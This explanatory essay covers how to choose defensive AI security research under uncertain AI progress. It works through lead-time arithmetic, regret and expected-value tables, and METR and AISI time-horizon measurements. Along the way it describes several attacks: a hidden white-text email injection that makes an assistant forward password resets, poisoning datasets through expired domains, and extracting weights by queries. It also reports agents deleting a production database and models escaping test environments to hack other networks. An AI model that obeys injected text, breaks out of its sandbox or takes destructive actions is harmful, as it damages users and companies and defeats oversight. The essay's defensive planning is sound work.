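# Choosing defensive AI security research by forecasting what AI systems will be able to do

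## The choice facing a security researcher when AI progress is uncertain

Defensive AI security research looks for ways to stop attacks on AI systems, attacks that people carry out using AI systems, and damage that AI systems do when they act on their own. Most of these systems are large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text to predict what comes next, or products that companies build around them. A defence can take years to get from an idea to everyday use, and the models change several times in that span. Researchers therefore have to choose their problems before they know how capable AI systems will be when the defence is ready, or how much those systems will do without supervision.

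### What the research covers

Part of the field protects the AI system itself. In prompt injection, an attacker puts text into material that a model reads, such as a web page or a document, and the model follows the attacker's instructions. Data poisoning happens earlier, while a developer is collecting training data. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who worked at Google DeepMind and has been at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, since March 2025, showed how cheap it can be. Popular image datasets are lists of web addresses, and some of the domains had expired, so he bought them. That gave him control over 0.01% of each dataset, which he says would have been enough to poison the training data of anyone who downloaded the images in that period. Attackers may also try to steal a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because whoever has them can run a copy. They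 may not need to break in to do so. In 2020 Carlini, Matthew Jagielski and Ilya Mironov reconstructed the parameters of a remote neural network almost exactly, layer by layer, by sending it queries.

Other researchers protect ordinary software and its users from attackers who use AI. CyberGym, a benchmark from Dawn Song's group at Berkeley, tests whether models can find known vulnerabilities in about a thousand programs. The best model scored around 13% when the group wrote its paper in 2025. Carlini (2025) reports in *Are large language models worth it?* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached 66% by November when given thirty attempts. Some of that increase presumably comes from the thirty attempts, but Carlini thinks it is fair to count them because an attacker can see immediately whether an exploit works and try again if it doesn't.

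The remaining work limits the damage an AI agent can do. An agent is a system that takes actions, such as running code, sending messages or changing files, whereas a chatbot only produces text. An agent can do harm even without an attacker. Carlini describes programmers who connect a model to their company's production database and then find that the model has deleted it. A more serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI announced that two of its models had broken out of their test environments and hacked into other companies' networks (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026).

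Others divide the field differently. In the 2023 lecture *Computer security in the age of large language models*, Carlini split it into machine learning for security and the security of machine learning. Draft guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, has three focus areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting AI-enabled attacks. Neither scheme has a separate category for containing agents.

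### One weakness, from chatbot to agent

A stranger can attack an AI assistant that reads email by sending the user a message with a line of white text on a white background, instructing any AI system that reads it to forward the user's password-reset emails to a certain address. The attack can work because the model receives the user's request and the stranger's message as one stream of text and can't reliably tell which has authority.

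The same flaw can do more harm when the assistant can do more and more time passes before a person checks its work. If the assistant is a chatbot that can only summarize the message a user pastes in, the worst outcome is a misleading summary, and the user still has the original on the screen. If the same model can send mail, the hidden line can cause a theft, although a user who approves each outgoing message may catch it. Suppose instead that an agent runs the mailbox, the calendar and the supplier payments from Monday to Friday with nobody watching. It reads the line on Monday, copies it into the notes it keeps for later steps, and acts on it all week. Its replies may also carry the line into other mailboxes, where other people's agents read it.

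Users give coding agents nearly full control of their computers, and each day that nothing goes wrong makes the practice feel safer. In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, compared this to the habits that preceded the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and predicted an equivalent disaster with coding agents within a year. The worst case he described is a worm that spreads by prompt injection and adds itself to every software package its victim can publish.

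Autonomy matters to a defender at least as much as raw skill does. Autonomy here means how much of a task an AI system can carry out without human help, including choosing and correcting its own steps. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) instead uses the word for the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user, and treats that as a separate decision from how capable the model is. A model's ability limits how much it can do alone, and developers and users decide how much of that to allow. At present they seem to allow less than models can handle. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the longest sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, grew from under 25 minutes of uninterrupted work to over 45 within three months. The growth was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a hint that existing models could already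 work alone for longer than people let them. (These figures are elapsed time, unlike the more common time horizon, which measures how long a skilled human would need for the task.) Exposure to prompt injection can therefore grow within a quarter even if no new model is released, and a researcher who forecasts only benchmark scores will miss that growth.

### Why the choice comes early

The lead time of a defence is the time from starting research on it until it is widely used. Researchers must test an idea after finding it, and this takes a long time because a defence that withstands its inventors' attacks often fails against other people's. In 2018, Carlini, Anish Athalye and David Wagner examined the defences against manipulated inputs that researchers had presented at one leading machine-learning conference that year, and showed that most did not work.

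Adoption can be slower still. NIST took most of 2025 to draft guidance that only tells organisations how to manage the problem, even though it was trying to hurry. ClearanceJobs' *NIST Releases New AI Cybersecurity Framework and Its Just the Beginning* (2025) reports that NIST published a concept paper in February, held a workshop in April, met over the summer with a community of more than 6,500 people, and released a preliminary draft in December for 45 days of comment. Changes in cryptography take longer. In July 2026 Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), described the move to quantum-resistant encryption as still under way.

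AI models have improved quickly on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions on which people outside the field score about 28%. According to Carlini, the best models scored 55% at the time of a 2024 conference paper and 92% about a year later. He has doubts about what the test measures, since its questions were written for humans and cover only biology, physics and chemistry, but he regards the rise as a rough sign of progress. A three-year research project begun when that paper appeared would still have had about two years left when the best models reached 92%.

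### Forecasts, scenarios and deep uncertainty

A forecast is a statement of what will happen by when, with a probability or a range attached. For example, Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, considers a sceptic who lists problems that are trivial for people but that the sceptic thinks no model will solve soon, and he puts 70% on models solving them within a year or two. Willison's prediction has a date but no probability, so it is harder to score and to plan with. A scenario is a consistent description of one possible future, with or without a probability, that planners use to test their plans. *AI 2027*, a detailed story of very fast AI progress that a group of forecasters published in 2025, is an example. Carlini finds it coherent but quite unlikely. An unlikely scenario can still be useful, because a plan could fail in that future and the planner may want to know how.

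AI progress looks like a case of deep uncertainty, so a security researcher cannot simply take the best forecast and work on whatever it makes urgent. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines the term as a situation where experts or interested parties do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them. Any one of these is enough, and AI security arguably has all three. Experts disagree about how the system works, including whether AI systems will speed up their own development. Their probabilities also change. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that *AI 2027*'s forecasters drifted towards FutureSearch's later dates during 2025, and that two of them returned to earlier dates in the first quarter of 2026. People who agree on the odds may still disagree about how to weigh a privacy leak today against a catastrophe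 in ten years.

*Prediction in Cyber Security* (Roque, 2018) lists the adversary as one of the obstacles to prediction in security, since attackers may react in ways the analyst did not expect. Even with a perfect forecast of what AI models will be able to do, a researcher would not know how attackers will choose to use them.

RAND researchers object to what they call "predict-then-act", in which planners settle on a forecast and then choose the best action for it. The researchers are promoting their own method, which is a reason for some skepticism, but their criticism fits this case well. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes ask which actions today will serve long-term interests instead of asking what the future will bring.

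### Carlini's case for wide error bars

Carlini published his essay on 13 March 2025, a week before he joined Anthropic. He wrote that he would not be surprised if language models outdid human experts at most economically useful cognitive work within three to five years. He also would not be surprised if the best models of 2030 were cheaper and better in ordinary ways but had changed nothing fundamental. He expected something in between, but argued that it is a mistake to rule out either extreme. He addressed this argument to both alignment researchers in San Francisco, who found him too sceptical, and ordinary programmers, who found him too credulous. He had earlier built a small application for readers to record their own forecasts.

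Carlini's case for fast growth starts with the previous five years, in which models had gone from writing barely coherent paragraphs to doing mathematics at the level of an early PhD student. He adds that some technologies help to make their own successors, as each generation of precision machinery makes the parts for a finer one. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had just done something similar when it gave its v3 model hard problems, reinforced whatever had led to right answers, and got the much stronger r1. He responds to those who expect a hard ceiling by pointing out that physics explains why a tower cannot reach the moon, but no comparable law limits language models. Models have already broken several proposed ceilings. For example, sceptics held that models could not reason beyond a fixed number of steps, until developers trained them to write out intermediate steps. Carlini asks anyone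 who believes in a limit to write down now which result would change their mind.

Carlini used NASA's budget to illustrate how AI progress could plateau. NASA's share of the US federal budget was 0.1% in 1958, grew tenfold in three years and fourfold in the next four. It then halved within five years and never recovered, although an intelligent observer before the decline might have expected a moon base. Progress in language models has also relied on rapidly increasing spending: the most expensive training run cost tens of thousands of dollars in 2019 and tens of millions five years later. Data, computing power or investors' patience could run out, or the architecture could have a limit nobody has identified. Carlini's recent example of slower progress was GPT-4.5, an expensive OpenAI model that he judged only slightly better than GPT-4. He still believed that something fundamental would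 stop exponential growth, but admitted that he had no idea what.

The analogy with NASA seems weaker than the rest because, as he partly concedes, moon landings earned nothing, while language models have paying customers. But the argument holds without the analogy, as long as nobody can show either future to be impossible, and his own history supports that. From roughly 2018 to 2021 he regarded language models as "fun toys" with no practical use, and he was fairly sure that a system trained to predict the next word could not stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs. He held this view through several releases that others thought groundbreaking. He specialized in attacking neural networks, so expertise in the security of a technology evidently gives little protection against misjudging where it is going.

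### Which signs have appeared since

Carlini named observations that would favour one future over the other. As evidence for growth, he wanted to see within a year or two a paper or product that shows how to train the next generation of models on the outputs of the current one. This would do little to distinguish the two futures, because by his own description DeepSeek had almost produced it already. A more demanding sign would be models carrying out the research themselves, and the evidence for that is suggestive. According to a joint statement reproduced by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories include the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. These companies have an interest in the claim, and the signatories concede that the effect on the speed of progress is hard to predict.

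If AI progress plateaued, Carlini expected a run of incremental models like GPT-4.5, with little gain from further training, and perhaps a collapse in funding. The GPQA and CyberGym results of late 2025 are evidence against the run of incremental models, as is Carlini's later experience. In 2026 he told a security conference that current models find vulnerabilities better than he does, according to *Nicholas Carlini*, harryf's unofficial summary of the talk. He thought the next funding rounds, in the tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, would go ahead whether or not the models improved much, so a successful round of that size is weak evidence for growth.

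This evidence suggests that AI progress did not plateau in 2025. It is much weaker evidence against a later plateau, because his plateau scenario already allowed for another year or two of rapid gains, and his window for expert-level systems runs from 2028 to 2030. As of October 2026, both scenarios are still possible, though a plateau looks less likely than it did.

Carlini wrote in his November 2025 essay that the choice of which risks to work on depends largely on how good the models will get. He would advise against work on far-out dangers if he knew that progress was about to stall, and would recommend it if he knew that models would do any human task in two years. Because he does not know, he divides his time. Two or three years earlier, he spent nearly all of it on established problems such as data poisoning and model theft. He now spends about half on risks he once considered science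 fiction, and he also works on measuring how well models can automate attacks. He does not treat uncertainty as a reason to wait. When he joined Anthropic, he wrote a note, which Willison quotes in *Career Update*, saying that security needs a great deal of progress soon and that the work has to start now.

Half and half is one man's answer, and it fits his skills and his employer. Others in the field have to ask what will matter, given how capable and autonomous AI systems may be by the time a defence is in use. They also have to ask what must start now, because it will take longer to develop than the warning they are likely to get, and what can wait, either because a later start would still be in time or because work done today would fit only models that will soon be gone.

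## Decision rules for choosing research across several possible futures

A defence is ready before a threat only if researchers can develop it, and other people can put it into use, in less time than the threat takes to arrive. Let R be the research time, A the adoption time and T the time until the threat, with all three starting today. The lead-time condition is:

R + A < T

Suppose a team needs eighteen months to work out how to isolate AI agents from the rest of a company's network, and companies then need two years to install the result. If the team starts in October 2026, the defence comes into wide use in April 2030, just after Carlini's window for expert-level systems closes.

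This condition is modelled on one from cryptography. In *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, Michele Mosca (2015) asked when organisations must replace encryption that quantum computers will break. His inequality adds the years for which data must stay secret to the years the replacement will take. If the sum is longer than the time until a large quantum computer exists, the organisation is already late, because an attacker can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. Most AI defences need no term for secrecy, since a successful prompt injection does its harm at once. Data poisoning is closer to Mosca's case, because text an attacker plants today may sit in a dataset for years before a developer trains on it.

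Some threats, such as prompt injection, already exist. For these, T is zero and no new defence can meet the condition, but a defence that arrives in 2028 can still stop attacks in 2029. Its value then depends on how long it will work before models change or attackers learn to get around it. A filter that takes two years to develop and install, but works only on the models in use over the next eighteen months, would be obsolete before it was installed.

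A team can make a fair guess at R and A but not at T, so it needs a way to choose a project that doesn't depend on getting T right.

### Expected value and regret in an invented example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A research group can take on one of three projects. It could build filters, tuned to current models, that catch injected instructions. It could design limits on what an agent may do, so that an email assistant, for instance, cannot make payments no matter who tells it to. Or it could begin the long-term work of hardening data centres against state attackers who want to steal model weights.

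The group considers three futures for the autonomy of AI systems: a plateau, steady growth and fast growth. It scores each project by how much harm the project would prevent in each future. Filters score well if models stay roughly as they are and badly if new models keep arriving. Limits on agents don't depend on recognising an attack, so they stay more effective as new models arrive. Hardening matters most if models become valuable enough for a state to devote major resources to stealing them.

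| Project | Plateau | Steady growth | Fast growth | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | 7 (regret 0) | 3 (regret 4) | 0 (regret 10) | 10 |
| Agent limits | 5 (regret 2) | 7 (regret 0) | 5 (regret 5) | 5 |
| Hardening | 1 (regret 6) | 4 (regret 3) | 10 (regret 0) | 6 |

To find a project's expected value, the group multiplies each payoff by the probability of that future and adds the results. Suppose everyone agrees on 30% for steady growth but not on the rest. If p is the probability of fast growth, a plateau has probability 0.7 − p, and the expected values are:

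- Filters: 7(0.7 − p) + 3(0.3) + 0p = 5.8 − 7p
- Agent limits: 5(0.7 − p) + 7(0.3) + 5p = 5.6
- Hardening: 1(0.7 − p) + 4(0.3) + 10p = 1.9 + 9p

Agent limits beat filters when 5.6 is more than 5.8 − 7p, which means p is above 0.2/7, or about 3%. They beat hardening when 5.6 is more than 1.9 + 9p, which means p is below 3.7/9, or about 41%. Two colleagues who put the probability of fast growth at 5% and 40% should therefore both choose agent limits, and they don't need to agree on the forecast to make this decision.

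Minimax regret uses no probabilities. Regret is the gap between what a choice yields in a given future and what the best choice for that future would have yielded. The best payoffs in the three futures are 7, 7 and 10, so filters have regrets of 0, 4 and 10. The group chooses the project whose largest regret is smallest, which is again agent limits, with a largest regret of 5.

Whether the two rules agree depends heavily on one score, the payoff of agent limits under fast growth. Suppose the group learns that highly autonomous agents often find ways around their limits, and it lowers this score from 5 to 3. The regret for choosing agent limits in that future rises to 7, so a group that follows minimax regret switches to hardening, whose largest regret is still 6. The expected value of agent limits becomes 5.6 − 2p, which is the highest of the three when p is between 4% and about 34%. If the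 limits failed completely under fast growth and scored 0, that range would shrink to between 10% and 26%. Testing whether such limits hold against stronger agents could therefore help this group more than a better forecast would.

Minimax regret ignores probabilities, which can lead to a poor choice. In the changed example, if fast growth has a probability of only 5%, agent limits have an expected value of 5.5 and hardening has 2.35, but a group that follows minimax regret still chooses hardening. Adding a project that the group won't choose can also change which project it does choose. If the group adds a project that scores 0, 0 and 12 to the original example, that project's largest regret is 7, so the group won't choose it. But the best payoff under fast growth is now 12, which raises the regret of agent limits there to 7. The group then chooses hardening, whose largest regret is 6, although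 no score for either project has changed.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, objects to choosing work by minimising regret instead of maximising impact. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (80,000 Hours, 2026), a summary of an interview with him, lists this as a common mistake. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) His objection is mostly that people avoid a project, even when it is the better bet, because they imagine how foolish they would feel if AI made years of their work obsolete. The formal rule counts lost results and not feelings, so part of his objection does not apply to it, but the case with 5% suggests that he is right about the rule too. The rule seems most useful as a check for a group that has no probabilities it trusts and wants to know how badly a choice could turn out.

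### Robust Decision Making

Robust Decision Making is the RAND method behind the criticism of "predict-then-act". *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how planners use a model to find out how a plan performs under many different assumptions. Lempert and Popper trace the method to the early 1990s, when they were working separately on climate change and on eastern Europe's move from communism to market economies. Their colleague Steve Bankes, a computer scientist, was asking how an imperfect computer model could still inform a decision.

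The analysts begin by agreeing with the decision makers on the goals, the candidate plans and the uncertainties. They build a model that turns any set of assumptions into consequences, and Lempert (2015) stresses that the model should not favor any one set. They run every plan through many combinations of assumptions and collect the cases in which a plan misses its goals. They then use classification algorithms to help find what those cases have in common, a step they call scenario discovery. Once they know when a plan fails, they change it, often by adding a step that depends on later information, and run it again. People make the final choice, using the computer's results to help them discuss it. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to munitions, where planners have to choose a mix of weapons without knowing which conflict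 they will need it for.

The research group could do a small version by hand. Suppose it wants a payoff of at least 4 in every future. Filters fail under steady and fast growth, hardening fails in a plateau, and agent limits pass in every future. The group then varies its scores and finds that agent limits fail if their payoff under fast growth drops below 4. It provisionally chooses agent limits, knowing that the choice would fail if agents could get around them. The group could test for that early, or add some hardening work in case it happens.

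A robust choice in this sense does acceptably well in many futures, and somebody has to decide what counts as acceptable. With a threshold of 6 instead of 4, no project passes in all three futures. The method also can't test a plan against a future that nobody put into the model. There is no proven model of how autonomy turns into attacks, so a security group would probably be working with rough scores, and recombining them by computer wouldn't make them more accurate. The method's main benefit for such a group may be in finding out when a plan would fail, which is useful to know even when the probabilities are guesses.

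### Committing to one forecast

Some researchers would do better to choose one future and prepare for it. Deep work in security takes years of learning, and a team that expects AI capabilities to grow fast can hire people who understand hardware and physical security and keep them on one problem. Many defences also give little protection until they are nearly complete. For example, a data centre with two unguarded entrances is not much safer after one of them is secured.

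A shared forecast can also help people coordinate. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) give the example of Moore's Law in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models largely drafted and human researchers checked and revised. Moore's Law began as an observation about the number of components on a chip and became a plan for the industry, because each company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep to the predicted pace. They think shared AI timelines could similarly help safety researchers and regulators coordinate. The comparison seems weak for security, because chipmakers could make their forecast come true by building the chips, whereas defenders have little control over how quickly AI models improve.

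Research teams that all rely on one forecast also share its errors. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasters and AI companies move in the same social circles and have similar incentives. If ten teams each have an even chance of preparing for the right future, the chance that all ten are wrong is about 1 in 1,000 when they judge independently, but 1 in 2 when they all copy one forecast.

Even a confident forecaster usually gives a wide range of dates. *Broad Timelines* (Ord, March 2026) discusses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's single most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that it will have happened by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord divides this distribution into US presidential terms and gets 28%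 for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. A plan that covers only the most likely term therefore leaves out 65% of the probability.

A field that justifies its budget by naming a year also risks its reputation, because people may dismiss the whole concern if the year passes without the predicted events. Ord expects some people to react this way in 2027, because many news outlets reported *AI 2027* as a firm prediction.

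The lead-time condition also creates a practical problem for groups that commit to a single date. If the date is distant, a group may start hardening work in 2030 and finish it after the attackers arrive. A group that chooses an early date may refuse every project longer than a year and have nothing durable to offer in 2032.

### Whether short timelines deserve extra weight

The main argument for concentrating on early dates is that work counts for more if powerful AI arrives soon, not that early arrival is likely. Few people will have prepared by then, so each defender's contribution will be large. If powerful AI arrives late, there will be time to act later and many more people to do the work.

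This is an argument about expected value, so its conclusion depends on the probabilities and benefits involved. Suppose an early arrival has a probability of 20%, and an hour of work does five times as much good in that case as in the others. The early case then has a weight of 0.2 × 5 = 1, against 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for everything else, so the researcher should prepare for an early arrival even though they think it is unlikely. If the hour does only three times as much good, the early case has a weight of 0.6, and the researcher should prepare for the other cases instead. The weights are equal when the hour does four times as much good.

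According to the 80,000 Hours summary, Ord agrees that work for short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, and that it targets the period when society is least prepared. He recommends that governments, civil society and academics do more to hedge against short timelines. But he thinks people who already work on AI risk may now be betting on short timelines rather than hedging against them, though he isn't sure, because nobody can see the full portfolio of work.

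The extra time in later worlds helps only if people use it, and some of the most useful projects take years to build. Ord's example is Giving What We Can, which he and the philosopher Will MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage donations to the world's poorest people. More than 10,000 people have joined, and he estimates that it has had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. He also mentions AI governance, a field that now employs hundreds of people. Ten years ago, when he met Allan Dafoe, one of its founders, the phrase was unfamiliar to him. Ord picked these successes in hindsight, and most new organisations do not do nearly as well, but they show that the multiplier for slow work can be as large as the one others claim for urgent work.

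Ord then estimates how much value a slow project loses because transformative AI might arrive before it pays off. He defines transformative AI as systems that could take over the world if misaligned and that double the rate of scientific progress, and he gives it about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years. A book that needs five years to have an effect therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. The summary of his interview allows for a loss of up to 50%. Even with a 50% loss, a slow project is the better choice if, before that loss, it would do more than twice as much good as the fast alternative. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it stays the best about half the time once they account for the chance that AI arrives first.

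Security researchers probably have to subtract more than Ord does. His deadline is a civilisational change, and many attacks require much less capable AI than that. OpenAI's models broke into other companies' networks in July 2026, long before anything he would call transformative. A project on containing agents can finish too late for the threat it was meant to address, even if Ord's deadline is decades away.

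The lead-time condition also weakens the leverage argument. If the threat arrives in two years, a defence that takes three and a half has no leverage during the period that was supposed to matter most. Sarma and colleagues concede that events would overtake most of their own recommendations under the shortest timelines, and they advise starting at once and putting quick measures first. The leverage argument therefore favours work that can be ready soon, such as removing an agent's permission to make payments. It gives much less support to long projects started for fear that the threat will arrive early.

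### Leaving work to later AI systems

A researcher might also put off specific research. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, July 2014) argues that distant threats are hard to see clearly, so someone who works on one early may choose the wrong problem or the wrong solution, or do by hand what later tools would make easy. Ord thought that specific research done in 2014 could plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

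Ord gave several reasons for starting other kinds of work early. A field heading in the wrong direction gains more from turning sooner. People benefit from training for longer when they do it at the beginning, and an hour of recruiting could produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has stages that must happen in order. Ord was least certain about this last reason, which he called serial depth, because the business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most. This reason looks stronger in security, where people can't install a defence before someone has invented and tested it.

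In 2014, when a survey of experts put the median date for roughly human-level AI at 2040, Ord expected the main risk to be 25 to 35 years away. He recommended a decade of building general resources, followed by more specialised research. That decade is over, and his median for transformative AI is now 2038. Researchers can also see the threats much better than he could, because several now exist. By his own reasoning, the case for delaying specific work has weakened.

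AI tools strengthen the argument, because they could greatly reduce the labour that research takes. Take a project that would need 24 months by hand and 3 months with better AI systems. A team that waits for those systems finishes sooner than a team working entirely by hand if the systems appear within 21 months. However, a team that starts now can also use the systems once they arrive, so waiting saves labour but not time. If they arrive after 12 months, the team that started now has half the project left and finishes it in another month and a half, at 13.5 months. The team that waited finishes at 15 months.

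Leaving a filter to future AI systems still saves useful labour. A group could spend the year on work that those systems will not speed up much, such as persuading suppliers to change their products or getting a standard through a process like the one that occupied NIST for most of 2025. If AI shortens R but not A, adoption becomes the larger part of the lead time and the part most worth starting early.

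One danger of relying on this plan is that attackers will be able to use similar systems, perhaps sooner. The 80,000 Hours summary warns that AI may accelerate programming and capabilities research more than safety and governance, in which case society would be less prepared for each level of capability when it arrives. Ord also worries that a model secretly pursuing its own aims could pass them on to a successor it helps design. Anyone who asks a model to design restrictions on similar models faces the same problem. It therefore seems reasonable to delay tuning filters, but not research on containing agents.

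### One researcher's choice and the field's portfolio

In the invented example, any group that puts the probability of fast growth between 3% and 41% would choose to work on agent limits. That is sensible for one group, but if a hundred groups made the same choice, nobody would be hardening data centres. The hundredth group would also add much less than the first, so the payoffs in the table would no longer apply to it. A group therefore needs to know who else is working on a project before scoring it.

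Ord recommends specialisation, so that somebody covers each plausible timeframe without each person having to hedge against all of them. People who can achieve something now should carry on, and those with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years shouldn't give it up because AI might come first. According to the summary, the mistake is to treat one horizon as certain and let everyone else make the same bet. Specialisation also answers much of the case for focus, because a person can commit to one future while the field as a whole covers several.

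Whether hedging spreads effort too thin, as its critics say, depends on what a partly funded project produces. Suppose a funder gives two-thirds of its money to agent limits and one-third to hardening, and each project yields results in proportion to its money. The payoffs in the three futures are 3.7, 6 and 6.7, and the largest regret is 3.3, which is lower than for any single project. If defences instead need critical mass, so that a project with two-thirds of its budget yields only four-ninths of its full payoff and a project with one-third yields one-ninth, the payoffs fall to 2.3, 3.6 and 3.3. The largest regret then rises to 6.7, and the funder would have done better to put everything into agent limits.

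The second case probably describes a single small team better, so the critics have a point. A large field has enough people to bring several projects to critical mass, and beyond that size extra people usually add less and less, which makes spreading them more attractive. It is harder to justify Carlini splitting his own time in half, unless each half is enough for useful work or he learns something from one that helps with the other.

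No one is in charge of the field's portfolio, however. Funders can partly correct it by paying for missing work, and individual researchers can give extra weight to projects that few others have taken up. Both need a rough count of who is doing what, which would be useful and take little effort to produce.

### Staged commitment and signposts

A group can commit to a project in stages. It can fund the first stage, name the observations, or signposts, that would justify the next, and decide again when they appear. Roque separates what is unknown at the moment from what is unknowable in practice or in principle, and signposts can settle only the first. For example, a defender can find out by measurement that agents have become able to run an attack by themselves, but not whom the attackers will choose.

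Chapter 6 of the RAND report by Sarma and colleagues applies this kind of planning to AI. They begin with the common argument that preparing too late is worse than preparing too early. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, developers may release dangerous capabilities without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, the people who prepared in the 2020s still have the experts and testing facilities they paid for. They then set out the disadvantages of acting early, which are harder to see. Money spent on speculative dangers can't be spent on present ones, rules can favour large companies over small ones, and restrictions on AI models can cripple the defenders who use them. They also observe that the argument for preparing early, taken far enough, would justify almost any amount of precaution.

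Their solution is to sort policies by how much they depend on timelines. Technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems and the means to track trends are useful whether transformative AI comes in 2030 or 2050, so governments should fund them in either case. Strict safety requirements in the near term make sense only if timelines are short, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense only if they are long. Planners should say openly which assumption such a policy depends on, and revisit it as evidence comes in. A security group could sort its own work the same way. Test environments and records of real attacks would be useful in any future, while the filters in the example depend on a plateau and the hardening depends on fast growth.

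The paper also matches the timing of each policy to a type of evidence. It recommends that governments support innovation continuously, because research programmes take years to mature and are expensive to stop and restart. Economic policies can respond to job losses and wage changes, although governments must build the means of responding in advance. Security measures should respond to the capabilities models have demonstrated, before companies put those models on sale, and should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines.

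Two of these rules apply to defensive research, because it is both a security measure, which should respond to demonstrated capabilities, and research, which should continue whatever the forecast. The lead-time condition suggests a way to combine them. Researchers should develop defences with long lead times continuously, and people should install them once a capability has been demonstrated. If researchers wait for the demonstration before they start, R + A begins when T has nearly run out.

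The report is less consistent about how firmly to commit in advance. Its summary recommends concrete triggers for reassessment, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects by themselves or automating more than half of AI research. But Chapter 6 warns against treating indicators as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response, because thresholds are hard to specify ahead of time, people dispute their meaning when models cross them, and the right response depends on circumstances. It also notes that models have passed professional examinations and other remarkable milestones without any dramatic change in policy.

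The two positions are compatible if a trigger only obliges planners to hold a review. But the last piece of evidence could support the opposite conclusion, because policy may have stayed the same only because nobody had promised to change it. A research group that writes down "if agents escape this test environment, we move two people to containment" can still change its mind, but it will have to explain why.

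Chapter 6 lists five things to watch: reasoning on unfamiliar problems, the automation of AI research, economic usefulness, spending on computing power, and sensitive capabilities such as hacking. Sensitive capabilities matter most directly to a defender, and assessments of them can quickly become outdated. In early 2026, the chapter described models as having a limited ability to carry out complex operational tasks autonomously. OpenAI announced the July break-ins only months later.

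A signpost is useful only if it gives at least as much warning as the remaining lead time. For example, a threat might become serious when AI agents have a time horizon of 160 hours, meaning that they complete half of the tasks that would take a skilled person four working weeks. If the time horizon doubles every six months, which is again an illustrative figure, a signpost at 20 hours comes three doublings before the threat and gives 18 months of warning. That is plenty of time to change an agent's permissions, but a defence with a lead time of 42 months needs a signpost seven doublings before the threat, at a time horizon of an hour and a quarter.

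Committing in stages can shorten that lead time. If the group does the design work and finds suppliers now, leaving only 18 months of building and installation, it can safely wait for the signpost at 20 hours before spending the rest of the money. But the calculation is very sensitive to the doubling time. If the time horizon doubles every four months instead of six, the signpost for the 42-month defence drops from an hour and a quarter to about seven minutes.

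## Measured trends in how long AI systems can work alone

To place a signpost, a planner needs to know the length of the tasks AI systems can complete today and how quickly that length is growing. Two organisations measure both. METR, a non-profit, tests models mainly on software tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests them on hacking.

### How evaluators build a time horizon

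Evaluators first measure how long each task takes a person. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, then runs the AI model six times on each task and scores the results.

Models mostly succeed at tasks that are short for people and fail at long ones, so METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is:

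P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P(t) is the predicted chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which P(t) is 0.8, so (t/h)^b = 1/4. With b = 1, for example, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour.

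How reliable an AI system must be depends on the attack. An attacker who can keep trying without anyone noticing may accept a success rate of 50% or less, but someone who gets only one attempt needs a much higher one.

The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so a two-hour horizon does not cover everything an experienced employee does in two hours. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A defender therefore cannot determine from the horizon alone which attacks the model can already do every time.

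### AISI's cyber series

In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, AISI applied this method to tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained target. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the others. It found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if they resemble those in the test.

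AISI's estimate of the growth rate changed quickly. In November 2025 it estimated a doubling time of 8 months, which it published the next month in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. By February 2026 it estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when the first models trained to reason in intermediate steps appeared. It then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released to only about 50 companies. Both did substantially better than either trend implied. AISI could not tell whether these results were the start of a faster trend or a single jump.

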